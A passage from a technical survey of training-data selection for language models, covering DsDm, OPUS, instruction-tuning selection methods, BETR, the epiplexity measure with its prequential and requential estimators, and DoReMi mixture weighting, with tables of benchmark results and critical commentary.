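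Engstrom and colleagues estimated the effects from the gradients of four small models, with 125 million parameters each. They had 217 million candidate passages, far too many to estimate the effects by training models on random subsets and running a regression. A limitation of the linear form is that it gives an example the same effect whatever else is in the dataset, so a tenth page on the same subject counts as much as the first.

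On the tasks DsDm targeted, 125-million-parameter models trained on the data it selected matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with ten times the compute. DSIR and a fastText-based classifier often failed to beat random selection, even though their choices looked more relevant. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, DSIR picked encyclopaedic text on the Greek Old Testament and the Soviet government, while DsDm's picks included an advertisement for leather sofas.

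To test it on other tasks, Engstrom and colleagues selected data for an equal mix of SQuAD, Jeopardy (trivia questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). They then trained larger models on the selected data and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. The classifier and DSIR had their usual target, a mix of Wikipedia, books and well-regarded web pages. The table shows the average of the published accuracies for each category, with three benchmarks in each.

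| Category | DsDm, 1.3B | Random, 1.3B | Classifier, 1.3B | DSIR, 1.3B | Random, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 33.0% | 27.1% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| World knowledge | 34.3% | 29.7% | 31.8% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Language understanding | 60.5% | 61.2% | 59.4% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.4% | 54.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Symbolic problems | 9.4% | 9.0% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
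| All 15 | 38.3% | 36.3% | 35.6% | 35.2% | 38.3% |

The 1.8-billion-parameter model used twice the training compute, so DsDm's compute multiplier was two. A fourth method, semantic deduplication, scored 36.4%, about the same as random selection. The classifier and DSIR still did no better than random selection when they were given DsDm's three targets, so DsDm's advantage did not come only from better targets.

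The multiplier of two is an average over very different results, though. All of DsDm's net gain over random selection came from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories that resemble SQuAD and Jeopardy. It was slightly worse overall on the other nine benchmarks. None of the 15 benchmarks was a target, so DsDm did generalise to new benchmarks, but on tasks similar to its targets. In a smaller experiment with 760-million-parameter models, targeting LAMBADA alone lowered accuracy on world knowledge below that of random selection.

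### Choosing again at every training step

DSIR and DsDm both fix the dataset before training starts, although the most useful data may change as the model learns. OPUS, which Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, published in February, makes a new choice at every step:

1. Draw a buffer of candidate sequences (32 or 64, for instance) and a few passages from a proxy set that represents the target.
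2. Compute the gradient on each candidate and the average gradient g on the proxy passages.
3. Convert each candidate's gradient into u, the update that the optimiser would actually make.
4. Score the candidates, pick one at random with a probability that rises with its score, and repeat until the batch is full.
5. Train on the batch.

With a learning rate of η, a candidate's score is

U = η u·g − η² u·G

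where G is the sum of the updates from candidates already in the batch. The first term estimates how much the candidate would lower the loss on the proxy. The second penalises candidates that push the model the same way as those already chosen. This is the same kind of one-step approximation as the formula for small trial runs, except that OPUS ignores the shape of the curvature and uses the optimiser's update instead of the raw gradient. The probability of picking a candidate is proportional to exp(U/τ), where a lower τ makes the choice less random.

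Scoring candidates by the optimiser's update instead of the raw gradient can change which one scores highest. In a model with two parameters and a proxy gradient of (1, 1), candidate A with raw gradient (3, 0) scores 3, and candidate B with raw gradient (0, 1) scores 1. But the AdamW optimiser divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size. If recent gradients have been about 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, A's update shrinks to (0.3, 0) while B's stays at (0, 1), so B scores higher.

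OPUS keeps the extra compute to 4.7% by scoring only 512 tokens of each sequence and compressing the gradients. According to *DAiSy* (2026), existing methods of this kind have seen limited use in production because of the compute and memory they need. *OptiSelect* (2026) also ranks candidates by the optimiser's update at each step.

In the main experiments, the proxy set was 30 million tokens of web documents that resembled questions from ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) on 30 billion tokens from the FineWeb web corpus, with either AdamW or Muon as the optimiser. They compared OPUS with random selection, five static filters including DSIR, a rule that picks the sequences with the highest loss, and GREATS, which scores candidates by raw gradients. OPUS had the highest average score on the ten benchmarks in all four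 combinations of model and optimiser, and beat random selection by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

One of these gains is much less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from a benchmark on which both methods scored below chance. For GPT-2 XL with Muon, OPUS averaged 41.75% and random selection 40.29%. On WSC, a two-option test of what pronouns refer to, OPUS scored 48.1% and random selection 36.5%, while guessing would give 50%. On the other nine benchmarks, OPUS led by an average of only 0.3 points. WSC also accounts for most of the evidence that random sampling is better than always taking the highest score, and all of the evidence here that a proxy matched to the benchmarks is better than an ordinary one. Without WSC, the ordinary proxy did slightly better.

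Wang and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 XL models on six benchmarks they call out-of-distribution, none of which they had used to build the proxy.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Random | DSIR | FineWeb-Edu classifier | GREATS | OPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (selected reasoning tasks) | – | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| RACE-Middle (school reading tests) | 25% | 24.6% | 25.1% | 26.8% | 26.0% | 25.8% |
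| RACE-High (school reading tests) | 25% | 25.2% | 26.2% | 25.9% | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| AX-b (logical entailment) | 50% | 52.5% | 53.5% | 55.3% | 57.3% | 58.4% |
| AX-g (entailment and gender) | 50% | 50.0% | 49.4% | 50.0% | 50.8% | 50.6% |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 50% | 66.4% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| Average | | 38.1% | 38.7% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 40.1% |

OPUS again has the best average, 2 points above random selection, and half of that lead comes from AX-b. On StoryCloze, the only multiple-choice test where every model clearly beat guessing, DSIR did better than OPUS. Models of this size are too weak for most of these tests to distinguish the methods. The results still give some reassurance that OPUS didn't raise benchmark scores while making the model worse at other tasks. Its loss on held-out web text from ten subject areas also supports this, since it was slightly lower on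 average than any other method's.

### Instruction tuning with millions of candidates

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on prompts paired with good responses. There are fewer candidate examples than in pretraining, so a team can run a language model over all of them, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to pick the best ones. In most published tests, researchers selected about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of methods with a pool of 5.8 million in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*.

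They used Llama 2 7B and seven tasks, including exam questions, school mathematics, programming and general chat. The methods fall into a few groups:

- RDS+ represents each example by a weighted average of the internal activations of the model that is about to be trained, and selects the examples closest to a small set of queries from the target task.
- Two other methods do the same with ready-made embedding models, GTR and NV-Embed.
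- LESS compares the gradient on each query with the update that each candidate would cause, much as OPUS does, but before the main training run.
- The perplexity methods take the examples with the highest loss, or those in the middle of the range.
- IFD divides the loss on a response when the model sees the prompt by the loss when it does not.

The first two results columns give the average score when the researchers selected 10,000 examples for each task separately. For the last column, they selected one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks.

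| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million | One set for all tasks, from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| NV-Embed embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
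| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |

Only RDS+ and GTR improved with the larger pool. NV-Embed did slightly better than balanced random selection on single tasks but worse when one dataset was selected for all seven. IFD and the perplexity methods did worse than random selection with the small pool and worse still with the large one. This is probably because a flawed score does more harm when selection is stricter. Choosing 10,000 examples means taking one in 20 from a pool of 200,000 but one in 580 from a pool of 5.8 million, and the examples with the most extreme losses are often broken or odd.

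RDS+ roughly matched training on the entire pool and also beat Tülu 2, a hand-curated mixture of the same size, which scored 49.5. However, running the model over millions of examples takes a lot of compute, and Ivison and colleagues found that this was worth the compute only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more.

LESS is missing from the larger comparisons because it needed too much compute to run on the full pool, so its absence is not evidence about its quality. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, examined it more closely by separating how a method represents examples from how it picks them. They sorted a pool by distance from the target queries, divided it into ten bands and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. LESS was the only method for which closer examples reliably gave a lower loss on the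 queries. But a lower loss did not always mean better answers. When Llama 2 7B was trained on the closest band from each method, the examples chosen with an embedding model gave better results than those chosen with LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss.

When Nayak and colleagues selected between 500 and 10,000 examples, LESS was best on three of the five tasks. The advantage of targeted selection was clearest for small selections, and random selection often did as well for larger ones. With a different candidate pool, RDS+ and the embedding model did as well as LESS or better. It is hard to recommend any one method on this evidence, but it does support including random selection in every comparison. *LESSER* (2026), a variant that needs less compute, uses only the gradients of the model's output layer and performs nearly as well as LESS on some tasks.

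Ivison and colleagues also tried RDS+ with no queries from the seven test tasks, using prompts from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult requests to chatbots. With the Tülu 2 pool, the average score was 50.4, almost as good as selecting for the test tasks themselves, and they took this as a sign that a high-quality query set generalises to unseen tasks. With the newer Tülu 3 pool and Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection. The Arena Hard data gave the best score of any on AlpacaEval, a chat test, but accuracy on SQuAD was 66.3%, compared with 87.4% for random selection. Selecting with Arena Hard prompts was good for chat with both pools, but good for most other tasks only with the Tülu 2 pool.

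### Why other tasks gain or lose

Selecting data for one task can help with another that needs the same knowledge or skill. The clearest evidence comes from Apple's study *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Its method, BETR, uses embeddings to score each web document by its closest match to any benchmark question. A fastText classifier then learns to predict which documents score in the top tenth, and BETR keeps the best 10% of the tokens.

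The researchers first selected training data for ten standard benchmarks, one at a time, using 7-billion-parameter models. The model trained on data selected for WinoGrande, a test of pronouns, scored 75.7% on LAMBADA, the same as the model trained on data selected for LAMBADA. Selecting for easy science questions gave 48.1% on the MMLU exam, close to the 48.9% from targeting all ten benchmarks together. But selecting for WinoGrande gave only 27.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. For five of the ten targets, the average score across all ten benchmarks was lower than with no selection.

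A broader set of targets should cover more of the skills that an unseen task might need. To test this, the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks and held out the ten standard ones, then did the reverse. They trained these models on 1.4 trillion tokens and used the fastText filter from DataComp-LM as the baseline.

| Selection method | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
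| DCLM-Baseline filter | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |

Choosing training examples to target the ten standard benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points but lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 2.1. This is overfitting to the benchmark suite, even though no test questions leaked into the training data and the ten benchmarks seem varied, covering science, trivia, common sense and language.

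Targeting the 39 benchmarks did about as well on the ten held-out benchmarks as the DCLM filter did. That is a modest result for a method with so many targets, but the comparison favours the filter, because its designers had chosen its positive examples by checking scores on standard benchmarks. Scores on the held-out benchmarks did not improve when the researchers went from one target to five, but rose steadily as they added more. All 49 benchmarks are in English, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks further from the targets.

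It isn't always obvious which targets are representative. Selecting web pages that resemble code from GitHub lowered the average on the ten benchmarks from 56.0% to 52.3%. Selecting pages that resemble school mathematics problems raised it from 56.0% to 60.4%, nearly as much as targeting the 39 benchmarks (60.9%). Perhaps the mathematics problems helped because, like the benchmarks, they consist of questions and answers.

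Narrow selection can also do harm by making the data less varied. Engstrom and colleagues suspected this was why DSIR and the classifier failed to beat random selection in their tests. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) found that LESS did well on the tasks it targeted but averaged 39.9 across all tasks, compared with 41.3 for the method the paper proposes. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) selects fine-tuning examples for their variety, without a target task, and reports better generalisation after a later stage of reinforcement learning.

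As with quality filters, a larger training budget favours looser selection. In the Apple study, keeping the top 3% of tokens worked best at 10²⁰ training operations, and keeping the top 30% worked best at 10²³, even though no model saw the same text twice. DsDm's main test and all of OPUS's from-scratch runs used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Their gains on target tasks may well carry over to larger models, but probably with much looser selection.

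## Measuring the value of data when the future task is unknown

Choosing data for known tasks helps mainly with those tasks and similar ones, but the developers of a general-purpose model cannot list everything its users will ask of it. They would therefore like to measure a dataset's value without specifying a task. Finzi and colleagues attempted this in January 2026 with epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure. It has a precise definition and two workable estimators. Early measurements are encouraging, but there is still little evidence that it predicts performance on new tasks.

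### Structure and the remainder

Treat a dataset X as a random draw from whatever process produces such data, and let T be a limit on computing time. Consider every program P that can, within that limit, calculate the probability of any possible dataset and generate datasets with those probabilities. If the program is |P| bits long, describing the program and then the dataset takes |P| + log₂ 1/P(X) bits. Let P* be the program that minimises the average of this total:

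P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }, over all programs that run within time T.

Epiplexity S and time-bounded entropy H are the two parts of the minimum:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy sum to the minimum description length with a time limit added. Epiplexity is the part that describes the patterns, and time-bounded entropy is the part that remains unpredictable once the patterns are known.

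Random noise, such as a series of coin tosses, and simple repetition, such as 0001 repeated, both have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes each as well as a longer one could. They differ in entropy, which is about n bits for n random bits and close to zero for a repeated pattern.

Epiplexity is high only when each extra bit of a long program saves at least one bit in encoding the data. Suppose a rule of grammar takes 1,000 bits to state and saves 0.01 bits per sentence. In a corpus of 50,000 sentences it saves 500 bits, so the best program leaves it out, but in a corpus of a million it saves 10,000 bits, so the best program includes it. Epiplexity therefore tends to grow with the amount of data, so a fair comparison needs datasets of equal size.

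### Why the time limit matters

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from true randomness. It might turn 256 random bits into a million. With unlimited time, a learner could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and find the one that produced the string, so the string really contains only 256 bits of information. A learner with a realistic time limit cannot do this. For a string of n bits, Finzi and colleagues proved that

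H > n − 2 − nε and S ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant and ε is the largest advantage that any fast test has in telling the generator's output from true randomness. For a good generator, nε is negligible. The million bits then count as almost a million bits of entropy and hardly any structure.

The proof uses a good predictor as a test for randomness. Probabilities add up to 1, so a program can save t bits or more on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of all strings. For example, it can save 10 bits on at most about one string in 1,000. If it saved 10 bits on the generator's output much more often than that, anyone could use it to tell that output from random strings, which contradicts the assumption that no fast test can do so. The average saving is therefore tiny. In practice, password hashes and randomly generated keys in configuration files likewise take up space in a corpus and give a model nothing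 to learn.

A time limit can also increase the amount of structure. Suhas Kotha's blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of all the theorems that the proof-checking language Lean accepts. With unlimited time, a few lines of code could describe them by listing every possible string and checking each one. A learner with limited time has to store useful mathematical patterns instead, which takes a longer program.

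Older measures of structure have no such limit. One of them, sophistication, introduced in 1988, would be low for the games of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules, because the rules and the learning algorithm are both short. Yet AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues also show that simply adding a time limit to sophistication does not work, because a tiny interpreter with a timer could then serve as the "model" for every string, leaving everything of interest in the data part.

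Epiplexity depends on both the dataset and the learner. It usually rises with compute because bigger models can extract more from the data. Finzi and colleagues found an exception with cellular automata (grids of cells that follow a simple rule), where enough compute made a short brute-force solution feasible.

Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length. This lower bound grows very slowly (the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40), so it does not show that real datasets contain much structure. Claims about how much structure text or images contain therefore depend on estimates.

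### Reading epiplexity off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. They then need to count the bits it takes to describe a trained network. Writing down every parameter is useless for this, because a network with 124 million parameters at 16 bits each takes about 2 billion bits whether it learned from an encyclopaedia or from noise. Describing how the network was trained works better.

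Prequential coding does this with a sender and a receiver:

1. Both start with the same untrained network.
2. The sender uses the network to encode the next batch of training data. The number of bits this takes is the network's loss on the batch.
3. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train their networks on it in the same way, so the two networks stay identical.
4. They repeat this until the data runs out.

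The receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network, and the length of the message is the area under the loss curve. To isolate the network, Finzi and colleagues subtract the bits that the finished network would need to encode the same data. If Zᵢ is batch i, Pᵢ the network just before it trains on that batch and P_M the finished network, the estimate is

S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

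On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final value. The table gives this area for three invented curves with five batches each.

| Loss on each batch, in bits | Sum of losses | Five times the final loss | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 | 23 | 10 | 13 |

The flat curve is consistent with noise. The curve that drops at once suggests a simple pattern that the network learns from a single batch. The curve that keeps falling has the highest estimate because the network continues to learn new regularities. Selecting data for low final loss would favour the simple pattern, while selecting for difficulty would favour the noise.

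A single loss curve gives only a rough answer, because the definition requires the shortest total description within the time limit T. The full procedure therefore trains networks of several sizes and compares them at different points in training. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens and then using it to encode a dataset of M tokens takes about 6ND + 2NM operations. The procedure keeps the N and D that give the shortest total description without exceeding T.

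This method is attractive because it needs only ordinary training, and a team that has saved the loss curve of an earlier run can calculate a rough estimate with almost no extra computation. The run should not repeat data, because in a second epoch part of the fall in loss comes from memorising particular texts.

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the estimate is not a rigorous bound. First, it subtracts one upper limit from another. Suppose the message for the data and network together takes 100 bits when the shortest possible one takes 95, and the message for the data alone, given the network, takes 80 bits when the shortest possible one takes 60. The estimate is then 20 bits, but the true difference is 35. Second, even if the difference were exact, the argument would show only that a program of that length exists, and that program might take far too long to run.

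### Adding up the gap between a teacher and a student

Requential coding avoids the subtraction. Finzi and colleagues outlined it in January, and Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, set out the full method in July. A teacher network trains on real data in the usual way. A student network, the one whose description length the researchers want to know, trains only on text that it generates itself:

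1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches, using a random seed that the sender and receiver share.
2. The sender picks one of them by a rule that makes the chosen batch equivalent to a random sample from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen candidate.
4. The student trains on that batch.

The receiver has a copy of the student and the seed, so it can regenerate the chosen batch and repeat the training without the teacher or the real data.

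If Q is the teacher's distribution and P the student's, the number of bits per step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

KL(Q‖P) = E[log₂ Q(x)/P(x)], with x drawn from the teacher.

Suppose the next token is a fair coin toss. The teacher gives heads and tails 50% each, while the student still gives them 75% and 25%. Sending the result of the toss would take 1 bit, but the divergence is only 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.21 bits. Once the student also gives each side 50%, the divergence is zero, although the toss is no easier to predict. Adding up the divergences over all steps therefore measures what the student learned from the teacher and leaves out the randomness of the data.

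Qiu and colleagues prove that a step takes at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits on average. With batches of a million tokens or more, the extra terms are negligible.

Researchers can measure the length of the message without sending it. They sample batches directly from the teacher, train the student on them and record the divergence at each step. According to Qiu and colleagues, this takes about 2.33 times the arithmetic of ordinary training and twice the memory, or only a third more arithmetic if saved copies of the teacher already exist. Finzi and colleagues found the method 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential one in practice, because generating text from the teacher takes time. Actually sending the message could be impractical, because at a divergence of 40 bits the sender would have to examine about a trillion candidates for a single step.

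Unlike the prequential estimate, the result is the length of a description that someone could decode in a known time. This length is an upper bound on the best total description length, but it is not a strict bound on epiplexity, because the best program might be longer and save even more bits on the data.

The prequential and requential estimates mostly agree on which datasets have more structure, especially when the datasets are of similar kinds, but the prequential estimate is usually several times larger. Finzi and colleagues explain the gap by showing that the prequential estimate approximates requential coding with a fully trained teacher, so the student starts far behind. A teacher that learns alongside the student stays closer to it, which shortens the message. The researchers recommend the prequential method for rough rankings and the requential method when accuracy matters, and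 warn that the two might not agree on other data.

### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare web pages from OpenWebText, chess games from Lichess and small images from CIFAR-5M. They trained networks with up to 160 million parameters and set a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Kotha writes in a commentary that the main experiments used only the prequential method, but this comparison did not.

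The paper gives the amount of data as 1 billion tokens of each kind in a figure caption, but as 5 billion in the main text and the appendix. The compute limit supports the larger number. Training the largest network on 5 billion tokens and then encoding 5 billion takes 8 × (1.6 × 10⁸) × (5 × 10⁹) = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is close to the stated limit. Using 1 billion tokens would take a fifth as many.

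Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most total information, but more than 99% of it was random detail such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Even in text, structure was a tiny part of the total information. Qiu and colleagues also report far more learnable structure in text than in images, but the two teams share several members, so their result is not independent confirmation.

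The ranking fits the common experience that models pretrained on text can do a wider range of new tasks than models pretrained on images. But the experiment doesn't test that explanation, since it compared only three datasets and didn't measure performance on any new task. A token was also one character of text or chess notation but one pixel of a greyscale image, so 5 billion tokens amount to nearly 5 million images or roughly a billion words, which may not be equal amounts of data in any useful sense.

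To extend the comparison to larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the number of training tokens:

loss = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

Here E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other constants describe how fast the loss falls as the model and the data grow. Applying the prequential method to this formula, with unlimited compute and a dataset of M tokens, gives

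S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1−β)

in nats. With the constants that Finzi and colleagues list, a trillion tokens of language come to about 90 billion bits of epiplexity, or 3% of the total information. A trillion raw pixel values from 32 × 32 images come to about 5 billion bits, or 0.15%.

The estimate for images depends heavily on the choice of tokens. When each token stands for a learned type of image patch (vector quantisation), the same formula gives about 14 billion bits for a 32 × 32 grid of tokens. A trillion patches cover more image area than a trillion pixel values, which may explain some of the increase. Finzi and colleagues suggest that patches also let the model focus on the content of the image. A low estimate for images in one format is therefore weak evidence of what a model could learn from them in another.

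### Five sources

Su and colleagues (August 2026) ran the most direct test of epiplexity as a guide to transfer. They used the five largest sources in the Pile: arXiv papers, GitHub code, PubMed biomedical articles, Wikipedia and PileCC, a collection of web pages. For each source, they trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on 15 billion tokens and estimated the source's epiplexity from the model's loss curve. They then measured each model's average accuracy, without further training, on seven benchmarks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and the LAMBADA word-prediction task.

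The correlation between epiplexity and average accuracy was 0.88 (p = 0.05). PileCC was highest on both measures, while arXiv and GitHub were lowest on both. The two rankings of the five sources differed only by one swap between neighbours (a rank correlation of 0.90). As a check, Su and colleagues also tested the overall size of the trained model's parameters, which had a correlation of 0.01 with accuracy.

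This correlation rests on only five points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.99 by the usual approximation. The same correlation across 20 sources would give an interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.95. Repeating each run with new random seeds makes each point more precise but doesn't add any points. Su and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. They could not include more of the Pile because its smaller sources would have needed several epochs, and the prequential estimate assumes fresh data.

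PileCC might instead have come first because it resembles the benchmarks, as FineWeb-Edu did on exam questions in *LLMs on the Line*. All the benchmarks are in English, and most ask about everyday situations or general knowledge, so web pages resemble them more than source code or mathematical papers do. The check on parameter size doesn't rule out this explanation. A better check would measure how closely each source resembles the benchmarks, perhaps with the n-gram ratios that DSIR uses, and test whether epiplexity still predicts accuracy among equally similar sources. Programming tests would also help. If epiplexity is a general guide, models trained on web pages should do well on them too, or at least better than the pages' resemblance to code would suggest.

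Finzi and colleagues found one other sign that epiplexity is linked to transfer in language models. ADO, a method that adjusts the proportions of data sources during training, raised both the estimated epiplexity and the scores on new tasks. ADO was not designed to raise epiplexity, which makes the result more interesting, but it is only one comparison between two ways of sampling the same corpus.

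### When the estimate measures slow learning

The prequential estimate rises when the loss falls more slowly towards the same final value. This higher estimate is often right, because complicated patterns take longer to learn. But a model can also learn slowly because its learning rate is badly chosen or its architecture suits the data poorly.

The invented curve 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 gives an estimate of 13 bits. If a better learning rate changed it to 8, 3, 2, 2, 2, the estimate would fall to 7 bits, even though the data and the final loss would be the same.

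Finzi and colleagues' full procedure reduces this problem. The total description falls from 23 bits to 17 with the better learning rate, so a search for the shortest total would find the better setting and give 7. This protection depends on how good the search is, and the search covers only one type of architecture. Finzi and colleagues think the remaining errors are unlikely to change the order of datasets when the gaps between them are large. That is reasonable for comparing text with images, but less reassuring for two filtered versions of the same web crawl, where the gap may be small. Su and colleagues' comparison of five sources used one model size and one number of tokens, so it did not include this search.

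### When the structure is irrelevant

Even an exact measurement of epiplexity would not guarantee good results on a particular task. A large collection of chess games almost certainly has more epiplexity than a short Swahili phrasebook, but the phrasebook is more useful to a model that has to greet people in Swahili. Once people start selecting data by its epiplexity, there is also a real danger that someone will add useless structure on purpose to raise the score. For example, if a team rewrote every web page in one of a hundred invented spelling systems, a model would have to learn the systems as well as the language, and the epiplexity of the corpus would probably rise.

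Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, tried to produce such a case in an experiment. Each training sequence had a long background of nested, repetitive patterns, followed by six tokens containing a small puzzle about whether two symbols belonged to the same group. The background was highly regular in dataset A, where only 10% of the puzzles had a meaningful answer, and less regular in dataset B, where 95% did. Li trained a small transformer on each dataset, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations to solve the puzzle. The OOD test changed the background and kept the puzzle the same.

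A proxy for epiplexity ranked A above B for all three random seeds, but the model trained on B was more accurate on the OOD test for two of them. When Li used only sequences with meaningful puzzles, the model trained on B did better for all three seeds.

The experiment is weaker evidence against epiplexity than it appears, because its stand-in for epiplexity was essentially the negative of the best validation loss. A file of zeros would score higher than both datasets on that measure. The repetitive background in A might well have been quick to learn, in which case the area under the loss curve could have ranked B higher. Li's general argument is sound, since a measure that ignores the task cannot distinguish relevant from irrelevant structure. But an experiment with either of the real estimators would have better tested how often this distinction matters.

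Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, found a similar gap with a different approximation to epiplexity, one that a program can calculate for every batch. In this method, due to Zhang and Levin, an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a linear map tries to predict those numbers from fixed random features of the same image. If the strengths of the map in its various directions are s₁, s₂ and so on, the score is

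½ Σ log₂(1 + η sⱼ²)

where η is a constant. For a fixed total strength, the score is highest when the strength is spread evenly. With η = 1 and a total squared strength of 4, putting everything in one direction gives 1.16, while spreading it over four directions gives 2. Vivekananda and colleagues proved that two encoders can have identical scores even though a simple classifier works perfectly with one and does no better than chance with the other.

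They also trained encoders on ImageNet for ten epochs, with two seeds. One version of the score, which used partly hidden images, produced very evenly spread representations and an accuracy of 7.0%. An objective that rewarded predictability more directly made the representations far easier to predict, but accuracy was only 3.3%. These accuracies are so low that the ranking may not hold for stronger models. The method also scores an encoder's output, whereas Finzi and colleagues' estimators score a dataset. The mathematical result still illustrates the same limitation, because a measure of how much structure there is does not show what that structure is about.

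### How far relevance and quantity go together

The best reply to these objections is that natural data may not behave like the counterexamples. To predict ordinary text well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning, which many other tasks also require. Li accepts that total and relevant structure can rise together, and says only that this is an additional assumption. The assumption is plausible for broad collections of human writing. For chess records, server logs or DNA sequences, the tasks that share the structure are probably much narrower.

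Finzi and colleagues also point out that the usual alternative, comparing datasets by benchmark scores, is vulnerable to contamination and overfitting. A measure that doesn't use benchmarks can't overfit to them. This is a good reason to want such a measure, but it isn't evidence that epiplexity is the right one.

Even if more structure is generally better, a team cannot choose sources by scoring each one separately, because their structure may overlap. Suppose sources A and B each contain 10 million bits of structure, 9 million of which they share, while source C contains 5 million bits found in neither. A and B together contain about 11 million bits, while A and C contain 15 million, so C is the better addition to A. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of epiplexity, which measures the structure a dataset contains beyond what a given model already has. They mention that it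 could help in choosing further data for a pretrained model, but did not test this. Su and colleagues' EpiSelect, a method for weighting sources during training, makes a related estimate of how much more each source would add.

For now, a team can use the prequential estimate to choose which candidates to test further. It could tune the learning rate, train the same small model for one epoch on an equal number of tokens from each candidate, and compare the areas between the loss curves and their final losses. If the area is small, a high final loss suggests noise, such as badly extracted text or lists of random keys, and a low one suggests boilerplate. The team can then evaluate the candidates with large areas on the development tasks. If two of them score about the same, the one with the larger area is probably the better choice for untested tasks.

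## Setting the proportions of data sources

Once a team has chosen and filtered its sources, it has to decide what share of the training run each one gets. These shares are called mixture weights. The simplest choice is natural weights, which make each source's share proportional to its number of tokens.

The proportions of data sources can considerably affect a model's performance. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2024) trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters each on different mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile. The models' average scores on 13 benchmarks ranged from 43.7% to 47.9%, and their accuracy on LAMBADA ranged from 18.9% to 33.5%. Researchers can't try every mixture at full size, so they have looked for ways to avoid doing so. DoReMi and regression use small models to set the proportions before the main training run, while ADO and EpiSelect adjust them during it.

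### DoReMi and the worst excess loss

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, proposed a method that needs no benchmark scores:

1. Train a small reference model on some starting mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy. At each step, measure its excess loss on each source, meaning how far its loss exceeds the reference model's.
3. Multiply each source's weight by e raised to the power of its excess loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Use them to scale the proxy's next update.
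4. Average the weights over all the steps, and train the large model on that mixture.

If wᵢ is the weight of source i, the procedure approximately solves

min over proxy models, max over weights: Σ wᵢ (Lᵢ − Lᵢʳᵉᶠ)

where Lᵢ and Lᵢʳᵉᶠ are the two models' losses on the source. Suppose two sources each have a weight of 50% and their excess losses are 0.5 and 0.1. Step 3 multiplies the weights by 1.65 and 1.11, which makes them 60% and 40% after rescaling. Subtracting the reference loss stops random noise from gaining weight, because both models predict noise equally badly.

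The objective resembles Arjovsky's worst-case measure of OOD risk. A model with a low loss on every source will also have a low loss on any mixture of them. But the maximum covers only the sources in the training set, so minimising it does not guarantee a low loss on kinds of text that none of them contains.

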